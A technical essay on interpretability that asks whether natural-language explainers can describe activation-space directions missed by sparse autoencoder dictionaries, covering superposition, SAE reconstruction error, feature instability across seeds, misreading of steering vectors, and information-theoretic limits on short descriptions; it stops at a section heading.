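# Can natural language describe directions in activation space that no dictionary method found?

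## What is a direction in activation space, and what would it mean to describe one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model turns the text into numbers and, at each layer and token position, computes a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, called the *activation* at that point. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, often by looking for directions in the space of possible activations that are associated with a recognizable property of the text, such as its language or topic.

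A *dictionary method* supplies a fixed list of directions, which people or other models then label. Newer systems, such as natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles, take any vector and produce a description in English. Their users therefore have to ask what a description of an unlisted vector would mean, a question that didn't arise with a fixed list.

### Activations, directions and projections

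Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer the layers share one running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*: every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) encodes the token itself, each a is the output of an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and each m is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Because the vector adds together the outputs of all earlier components, a reader who wants one contribution has to separate it from the total.

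The usual way to read an activation is to choose a *direction*, a vector of length 1, and take the dot product of the two, which is called the activation's *projection* on the direction. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and take the activation h = (2, 1, 2) and the direction u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection of h on u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. A second activation, g = (−1, 3, 0.5), has a projection of −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. If high projections on u went with text about sport, h would come from a passage about sport and g would not. We can also use a direction to change an activation. Adding 5u to h gives (5, 1, 6), whose projection on u is 7.8. Running the rest of the model from the altered vector is called *steering*.

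The direction u does not lie along any of the three axes, and in the residual stream there is no reason to expect it to. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which makes the individual numbers, called *neurons*, special. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so a property may lie along any direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that properties lie along directions at all. The survey finds good support for a weak version, in which some properties have their own directions, and lists several counterexamples to the strong version, in which all of them do.

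### More properties than dimensions

A three-dimensional space has room for only three perpendicular directions, so a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. For example, the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) has a projection of 0.58 on every axis. If a model used the axes for sport, French and computer code, and this fourth direction for legal text, a purely legal passage would also register as sport, French and code, at a bit over half strength. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost perpendicular, so any two overlap only slightly. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, models use such directions to encode many more properties than they have dimensions.

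*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks trained on artificial data. In one case, a network had only two dimensions in which to represent five properties. When all five were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was rare, networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions, because two rare properties seldom occur together and the interference between them therefore causes little error.

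Superposition would explain *polysemantic* directions, on which several unrelated properties project strongly. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron as a reason to stop using single neurons as the unit of analysis.

This explanation is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence, and estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in one language model have one main job. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single concept. Barez and colleagues also class superposition as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with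 enough neurons to give each feature its own. But the dispute is mostly about neurons, and most of the vectors that people want described come from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition there, because the need for compression is much greater.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very long list, one can try to learn the list. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this with two equations, given here in the form used by Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, with simpler letters:

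z = f(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The first equation encodes the activation h as a much longer list of numbers z, using the matrix E, the offset b and a function f that sets most of the numbers to zero. The second equation decodes z into ĥ, a reconstruction of h, by multiplying each column of the matrix D by its number in z and adding up the results. Training a basic SAE minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. A *feature* is one column taken to stand for one property.

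To see the penalty's effect in the toy space, suppose the dictionary contains the three axes and the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and the activation is (2, 2, 2). Two units of each axis reconstruct the activation exactly, with a penalty of 6. Using 3.46 units of the fourth direction gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 3.46. Training favors the second solution, so the SAE's output contains one property instead of three.

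Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective would be satisfied just as well if nobody could make sense of the directions. After training, a person or a model usually labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a fixed list cannot express a concept its entries do not span. This needs a small qualification for SAEs, because a large enough SAE can normally rebuild any vector by combining enough entries. One that Meng and colleagues used has about 262,000 entries, far more than the space has dimensions. An *off-dictionary* direction is one with no single entry close to it. A sum of hundreds of labeled features may match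 it perfectly without helping a reader understand it.

### Six kinds of direction

Vectors reach an explainer by different routes, and the route settles what one could hold a description against.

| Kind | How one obtains it | What could show a description to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entry | Take a column of an SAE's decoder, a neuron or a principal component | The texts on which it is active, and its effects |
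| Missed direction | Find, by other means, a meaningful direction with no entry near it | The evidence that led to it |
| Sum or difference | Add or subtract known directions or activations | The meanings of the parts, if meanings add |
| Contrast direction | Average the activations on two sets of prompts and subtract | The property in which the prompts differ |
| Random direction | Draw it by chance | Only its measured projections and effects |
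| Adversarial vector | Adjust the numbers until an explainer's output is wrong | Its measured projections and effects |

The claim that dictionary methods miss some directions is empirical, and the evidence for it needs separate treatment. Sums and differences of vectors are easier to obtain. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use two kinds. One follows word analogies, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should be close to the vector for "queen". The other subtracts a model's activation from that of a fine-tuned copy at the same token, hoping to isolate what the fine-tuning changed. Meng and colleagues added the directions of two SAE features, one for river names and one for overflowing, and their explainer produced "river overflow". They also reversed the signs of features. An SAE adds its features only in positive amounts, so the reverse of a feature is not in the dictionary and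 need not mean the opposite. For the reverse of "lessons learned", the explainer produced "lesson plan".

The meaning of a sum of vectors may not be the sum of their meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two vectors so that each steers a model toward its own task, but their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. Hewitt answers the objection that optimized vectors are unnatural by arguing that averages of activations in high-dimensional space are odd too, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural". The result does not show that sums of ordinary vectors behave this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But it does mean that a description of a sum based on the labels of its parts is a prediction that still has to be tested.

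A contrast direction may not exactly match the concept it was built to isolate. One well-known direction separates prompts that a model refuses from prompts that it answers, and steering along it makes refusal more or less likely. Barez and colleagues warn that such a success does not mean the direction is the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal. The subtraction also keeps any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length if the refused prompts are longer.

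A random direction can be *isotropic*, meaning equally likely to point anywhere, or *covariance-matched*, meaning drawn from a distribution with the same spread along each axis as real activations. If activations in the toy space have variance 16 along the first axis and 1 along each of the other two, the first axis contributes 16/18 of the expected squared length of a covariance-matched vector, compared with 1/3 for an isotropic one. The covariance-matched vector looks much more like something the model might have produced, which makes it the harder control for an explainer. If the explainer's output for real vectors is no better than its output for these, the reason cannot be that the random vectors are unlike real activations in their spread.

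An adversarial vector would be harder still, because someone would have found it by searching for the explainer's mistakes. Hewitt's vectors were optimized for steering, with no explainer involved, so they are not adversarial in this sense, but they give some idea of how much freedom such a search has.

### Three ways for a description to be right

Calling a description of a vector correct may mean that it *identifies* the vector, so that someone given the description could pick the vector out of a set of candidates. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test by Chalnev, in which the descriptions led to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the conversion from vector to text and back was working, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers did better than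 the system at classifying the same activations.

They may also mean that the description predicts *which texts* have high projections on the direction. Tigges and colleagues gave descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which could then distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because a description that gets only the broad topic right can separate a passage about sailing from a passage about anything else. Comparing against passages on neighboring topics would be a stricter test.

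Or they may mean that the description predicts what steering does. Šekrst and Geld take their example from earlier work in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" was active in an intermediate step toward the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would very likely not have produced that answer.

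A single description can pass one of these tests and fail another. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explainer that describes a vector in two parts. The first part is that the vector is active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it marks the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part is enough to pick the vector out from a set of candidates and, if accurate, to predict which texts activate it. The second part is a claim about what the state does. If we replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the description might identify the vector about as well as before. Steering would distinguish the two versions, because only the original predicts that adding the direction will make the wording gentler.

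Real labels show the same gap. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports steering a model with a feature labeled "mentions of tennis and related terms" on the prompt "My favorite sport is". Without steering, the model wrote about baseball. At strength 1 it wrote about soccer, and it mentioned tennis only at strength 2. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on unrelated prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not contain the name.

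For this reason, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, score every feature description twice, once against the inputs that activate the feature and once against the feature's effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that, in two Gemma 2 models, features closely tied to the input are mostly in early layers, while features with a strong, coherent effect on the output are mostly in later ones. A claim about steering also has to specify the strength, because the effect can change with it. The tennis feature is a mild example of this. Hewitt built a single direction that steers toward four different tasks at four different strengths, so no one phrase can correctly describe what adding that direction does.

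### What "meaningless" can mean

A description of a random direction can be true, because activations have projections on it as they do on any other direction. In the toy space, the activations h and g from before have projections of about 1.3 and −2.5 on the arbitrary direction r = (0.67, −0.67, 0.33). If we ranked a million passages by their projection on r, properties of the passages would determine which ones ranked highest.

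If an activation is roughly a sum of property directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property, then its projection on a random direction r is a sum over the same properties. Each property contributes its strength times the overlap between its direction and r. The overlaps are accidental and mostly small, but they are the same for every text. Someone who knew all of them could predict the projections from the text, and someone who knew only the largest would still do better than chance. A random direction therefore has true descriptions in the sense that concerns texts, though they may be long and messy.

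A random direction lacks a role in the model. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict a concept and to causally affect the behavior that goes with it. A random direction's activation can predict a concept to some degree by accident, but there is no reason to expect it to affect the behavior, since nothing in training led any component of the model to read from or write to that direction in particular.

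Both requirements are matters of degree, so they need a point of comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues note that common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and they ask researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. For a single direction, the natural alternative is a random one with the same spread. A direction is meaningless with respect to a given test if it does no better on that test than such random directions. It might be meaningless with respect to texts but not steering, or the other way round.

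A direction may represent a concept even if we can't find words for it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognize across contexts, and they allow that a model may have concepts for which people have no term. A direction for one of these would do better than the random directions on both requirements, but no short English description would capture it.

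## Which meaningful directions do dictionary methods miss?

An SAE rarely reconstructs an activation exactly. If the model uses a direction that the SAE's list lacks, that part of the activation will end up in the error, h − ĥ, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. Researchers also find gaps by comparing SAEs, since one SAE's list may include a direction that another's lacks. Both approaches find meaningful directions outside a given list, though part of the error may not consist of directions at all.

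### What the reconstruction leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error can be computed from the activation with one fixed matrix. For example, an SAE for the toy space of three numbers might have entries for the first two axes and none for the third. It would reconstruct h = (2, 1, 2) as (2, 1, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 2). The error is always the third number with two zeros before it, so one matrix computes it for every activation. If the error came from features switching on and off at the wrong moments, no single matrix could compute it.

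Engels and colleagues fitted such a matrix for SAEs from three language models, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on about 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn large regions of activation space. The predictable share was smaller for SAEs with longer lists, as one would expect if those lists had picked up some of the missing directions. But in the middle layers, for SAEs with about the same number of active features, the unpredictable remainder, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly the same size however long the list was.

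They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of their descriptions. These modest differences fit the idea that the predictable part contains more directions that have yet to be listed, but they don't establish it.

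The size of the error depends on how it is measured. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean activation. In some models, a single axis accounts for nearly all the variance, so an SAE can score very high by reproducing that axis. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an FVE of 99.96% for SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, even though they left 33% of the variance outside the dominant axis unexplained. That variance is only about 0.1% of the total. Across the models tested, with 64 features active at a time, standard SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant axis unexplained.

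Some of the error comes from the choice of training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained for a single domain with Gemma Scope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The specialized SAEs had an FVE about 15–20% higher. A direction missing from a general-purpose dictionary may therefore appear in one trained for the relevant domain.

A high FVE would not guarantee that the dictionary has the right entries, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial data from known features and tested which of them four kinds of SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four reached an FVE of 0.71 but recovered almost only the most common features. If real activations are similar, dictionaries are most likely to miss the rare features.

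### Different runs produce different lists

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which depend on a *seed*. If an SAE simply discovered the features that a model uses, changing the seed should make little difference to the list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (For directions, which have length 1, cosine similarity is the same as the dot product.)

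Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine of these Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

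Some of these unmatched features have clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A judge model used its description to predict which passages activated the feature, and the description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in another SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and was active on fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, and widely shared features were easier to describe on average. Still, someone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no feature for those citations.

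A larger experiment had more reassuring results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable share fell sharply in SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, which suggests that stability reflects something the model has learned. The unstable features were active less often and had little effect. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. Descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to concern pieces of words, with 39% containing "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

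Longer training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share leveled off at about 8%. This may be partly because SAEs can cover the same region equally well in several ways. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but they spanned largely the same subspaces. If a model uses many directions within one plane, two SAEs can cover the plane with features at different angles, and neither dictionary will contain the other's directions.

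Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered the features in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can make features unstable, though it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does apply, a direction can be missing from the dictionary even though the SAE captures most of the information that direction carries.

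### A longer list is a different list

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would capture all the directions that smaller ones miss. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. An added feature that improves the smaller SAE's reconstructions supplies something that SAE lacked, while one that makes them worse duplicates what was already there.

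A comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536, found that 657 features in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such features generally improved the reconstruction. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information that a coarser label for an existing entry would not have supplied.

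Many of the other features in the larger SAEs were finer versions of existing ones. In an earlier case that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split in a larger SAE into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Features can also combine. If a model represents three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can have one feature for each of the six properties, so that a blue square activates two features. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training favors the second arrangement for the same reason it favored one diagonal direction over three axes in the earlier toy example.

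To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. They also gave a language model only the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the description of the whole feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so they may not capture a fair amount of the Einstein feature.

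The combined direction for blue squares is off-dictionary for the small SAE but in the large SAE's dictionary, even though the model is the same. The words "blue square" would describe it equally well in both cases. Whether a direction is off-dictionary therefore depends on which dictionary is used, and doesn't affect whether the direction has a short description.

### Properties that need more than one dimension

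For some properties, no single dictionary entry would be enough. Hewitt mentions the days of the week, which some models arrange in a ring. If the ring were perfectly regular, each day would be about 51 degrees from the next, so we could place Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Each day has its own direction, but no single direction represents "day of the week", because the days on one side of the ring project positively onto any direction in the plane and those on the other side project negatively.

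*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent a curved shape like this one. It can use a small group of entries that together span the whole shape, or it can cover the shape with entries that are each active on one patch of it. On the ring, the first solution could consist of the two axes and their reverses. Tuesday would then be a mixture of two entries, and the entry (−1, 0) would fall halfway between Thursday and Friday. The label "Thursday or Friday" would describe when that entry is active but not why. The second solution could have one sensibly labeled entry for each day, but the list would not show that the seven entries form a ring.

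An explainer that receives one activation from the ring could correctly answer "Tuesday". It would need at least two vectors to describe the ring itself, because a single direction does not determine a plane.

### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

Researchers often use a contrast direction, the difference between two average activations, as a steering vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that interpreting such a vector by feeding it to an SAE and looking at which features become active can be badly misleading, even when the dictionary contains the relevant features.

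Mayne and colleagues studied a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which they computed from 340 pairs of prompts on Gemma 2 2B. It was much shorter than a normal activation. An SAE encodes an activation h as f(E h + b), so when h is short, the offset b largely determines which features become active. The corrigibility vector's two strongest features were 4888 and 15603, at 95.0 and 36.3. When Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features were strongest, at 89.1 and 35.9. Someone who interpreted the corrigibility vector from its SAE features would therefore mostly be describing the SAE's offsets.

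Making the vector longer does not help. Normal activations contain a constant part that is present whatever the prompt, and the SAE's offsets compensate for it. For example, random prompts produce strongly negative values in the direction of feature 4888, and an offset of 86.2 brings them to around zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the constant part, but the SAE still adds the offset that compensated for it. Rescaling the difference cannot restore the constant part.

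The other problem is that a difference can require negative amounts of a feature, which an SAE cannot output. Take two features in a two-dimensional space:

- Feature A has the direction (1, 0) and is active on text that resists correction.
- Feature B has the direction (−0.8, 0.6) and is active on text about sailing.

Suppose that A has strength 5 on the prompts that resist correction and strength 1 on those that accept it, and that B is inactive on both. The steering vector toward accepting correction is then

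v = (1, 0) − (5, 0) = (−4, 0),

or minus four units of A. For simplicity, let the SAE encode a vector by taking its dot product with each feature's direction and setting negative results to zero, with no offsets. The dot product with A is −4, which becomes 0. The dot product with B is (−4) × (−0.8) = 3.2, which stays. According to this output, the vector is about sailing and has nothing to do with correction. The reconstruction, 3.2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−2.56, 1.92), even accounts for 64% of the vector's squared length, so its score gives little warning.

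Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, which lacked corrigibility, so the steering vector should contain a negative amount of it. The SAE gave it an activation of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts but has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004. The problem is probably common, because 51.2% of the features active on either set were more active on the negative prompts.

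To fix this, they propose encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting. In the toy example, the SAE encodes (1, 0) as one unit of A and (5, 0) as five, with no B in either, so the difference is the correct −4. They left testing this for later work and noted that the result would include the errors from both encodings. The dictionary in this example already has the directions it needs, and the mistake comes from applying an encoder designed for activations to a difference between activations, which is not itself an activation. Vector-reading explainers may face the same risk, since many of them also learn from ordinary activations.

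### What if the neurons are already readable?

The gaps so far concern learned dictionaries. An MLP also has a built-in one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, which can be negative. These output vectors form a dictionary that does not depend on a seed or a chosen size. Most researchers moved away from it because neurons looked uninterpretable. Cammarata recalls a 2023 project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

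Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

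Other groups have found evidence for the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution to the output added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing which components produce an output. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

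That last figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply did not test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Cammarata calls the account a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on the chosen thresholds.

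If the account is right, some directions that SAEs miss will be the output vectors of single neurons, or sums of a few such vectors, and will already have labels. Steering vectors would also be easier to decompose. The MLPs' contribution to a difference in activations is a sum of neuron output vectors, each multiplied by the difference in that neuron's activation. This sum has no reconstruction error, and its coefficients can be negative.

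It would not put every direction on a list, though. The residual stream also carries the token's own encoding and the outputs of attention, neither of which comes from neurons. And a sum of 286,000 labeled contributions is too long to read, so someone would still have to summarize it. Shone and Dunlap themselves find that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, even if most of them represent related concepts. Clean neurons also would not rule out superposition in the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects it. The most useful consequence for explainers might be a new way to check their descriptions of unlisted directions, by comparing each description with the labels of the neurons that contribute most to that direction.

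### Missed by one list, or by all of them?

Every gap that researchers have identified is a gap in particular dictionaries. No study can show that all possible dictionaries would miss a direction, because there is always another seed, size, training text or method to try. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that more SAEs would keep finding new features for some time. As they added SAEs, the proportion of features found by only one SAE fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero. Once someone has found a direction by other means, anyone can also add it to a dictionary. The claim that dictionary methods missed a direction can therefore only mean that certain dictionaries, built without knowledge of it, did not contain it.

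The claim also depends on how close an entry has to be to a direction to count as a match. Leask and colleagues used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs. An entry at 0.7 accounts for 49% of a direction's squared length, and one at 0.4 for only 16%. Neither similarity is likely to arise by chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of around 0.04. But a direction that counts as listed at the lower threshold may have little in common with its nearest entry, and that entry's label could describe it poorly.

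To show that an explainer can describe directions that dictionaries miss, a study should therefore report which dictionaries it searched and how close the nearest entry was. Checking a single SAE is weak evidence because the features SAEs find vary so much from run to run. A much stronger comparison would include SAEs with several seeds and sizes, at least one of them trained on relevant text, as well as the neuron output vectors. Even then, the explainer might only be naming a combination of listed features, as with the blue square. Ruling that out would require checking that no sum of a few entries comes close to the direction.

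## How much of an arbitrary direction can a short text specify?

The length of a written description limits how accurately a reader can reconstruct a direction from it, however good the explainer is, because there are far fewer short texts than directions. Information theory lets us calculate this limit. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a paragraph of readable prose can specify only a small part of a direction drawn at random.

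### Counting the texts

A writer and a reader could share a codebook that assigns one vector to every possible text. The writer would choose the text whose vector is closest to the target, and the reader would look up that vector. A text that carries R bits is one choice out of 2^R, so the codebook would contain 2^R vectors.

Weissman (2018), in *Strongly Typical Sequences and Rate Distortion 2*, a set of lecture notes, derives the limit by comparing volumes. Put the targets in a ball of radius 1, and draw a small ball of radius r around each vector in the codebook. If every target is to be within a distance r of some codebook vector, the small balls together must cover the large one. Volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so each small ball has r^d times the volume of the large one, and

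2^R × r^d ≥ 1, which gives r² ≥ 2^(−2R/d).

A direction has a squared length of 1, so the share of it that the text recovers is at most

1 − 2^(−2R/d).

In three dimensions, halving the error from 1 to 1/2 takes at least eight small balls, or 3 bits, and leaves a quarter of the squared length unrecovered. In 3,584 dimensions the same improvement takes 3,584 bits. (Directions lie on the surface of the ball and not inside it, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface.)

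The volume argument requires every target to be close to a codebook vector. *Rate Distortion Theory*, a textbook chapter by Cover and Thomas (1991), proves that the same limit holds for the average error, even if a few targets are neglected. A number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. Once the reader has the text, only the error is still uncertain. If the error has a mean square of D, its entropy is at most ½ log₂(2πeD) bits, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with that mean square. The text must carry at least the difference, ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. Each extra bit per number therefore cuts the smallest possible mean squared error by a factor of four. Spreading R bits over d such numbers gives the same formula as before.

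The coordinates of a random direction are nearly independent Gaussian numbers. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing vectors, shows that each coordinate approaches a Gaussian with variance 1/d as d grows. It also states the limit for random directions in the form used here. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (Ann, Lee and Oh, 2026) points out that the proof of this limit wrongly assigned a d-dimensional volume to the surface of a sphere. The corrected limit has d − 1 in the exponent and a constant factor of about 0.99 at 1,000 dimensions. At 3,584 dimensions, the correction changes the results below by at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

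Real compressors come fairly close to the limit. With one bit per coordinate, the method of Zandieh and colleagues leaves about 36% of the squared length unrecovered, compared with a theoretical minimum of 25%. Its output is a string of bits that a reader can't interpret.

### The numbers for one model

Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, has activations of 3,584 numbers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, according to *Reviser* (2026). The remaining quantity is how many bits each token of a description carries, which has to be assumed. A figure of 3 bits is reasonable for ordinary prose. It amounts to choosing among eight equally likely continuations at every token, and good language models predict everyday text about that well. A description of 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words, then carries 450 bits, and the formula gives

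1 − 2^(−2 × 450 / 3,584) = 1 − 2^(−0.251) ≈ 0.16.

At the other extreme, if every item in the vocabulary were equally likely at each position, each token would carry log₂(152,064), or about 17.2 bits. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) counts only 151,643 regular tokens, which also gives about 17.2 bits.

| Description | Assumed bits per token | Total bits | Most it can recover of a random direction |
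|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens, very predictable prose | 2 | 300 | 11% |
| 150 tokens, ordinary prose | 3 | 450 | 16% |
| 150 tokens, dense prose | 5 | 750 | 25% |
| 500 tokens, ordinary prose | 3 | 1,500 | 44% |
| 150 tokens, any token equally likely | 17.2 | 2,580 | 63% |
| About 1,040 tokens, ordinary prose | 3 | 3,110 | 70% |

A text that reached the 63% in the fifth row would be a jumble of word pieces, code fragments and characters from many scripts, which nobody could read as a description. No encoding can reach 70% in 150 tokens, because that would take nearly 21 bits per token.

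Even the figures for prose are generous, because they assume that the codebook is ideal and that every word choice depends on the vector, whereas explainers usually pick words partly at random. Recovering 16% of the squared length corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.4 between the reconstruction and the target, which is the looser of the two thresholds that Leask and colleagues used to match SAE features. There are about 10^135 different 450-bit messages, but for a typical random direction, even the best one gives a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of no more than 0.4.

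The same limit applies to a list of dictionary features. Meng and colleagues used an SAE with 262,000 entries, and choosing one of them takes 18 bits. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the best single entry could on average recover no more than 0.7% of a random direction. Naming 25 entries takes up to 450 bits, so the limit is again 16%. A longer list could specify the direction more precisely, but only because it is a longer text.

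*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test by Chalnev that requires picking a vector out of a set, which is much easier than specifying the vector. Choosing one of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, which can recover at most 0.4% of a random direction. If the candidates were random directions, a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the right one would nearly always be enough to identify it, because the reconstruction's similarity to the others would typically be below 0.02.

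### Why real activations need fewer bits

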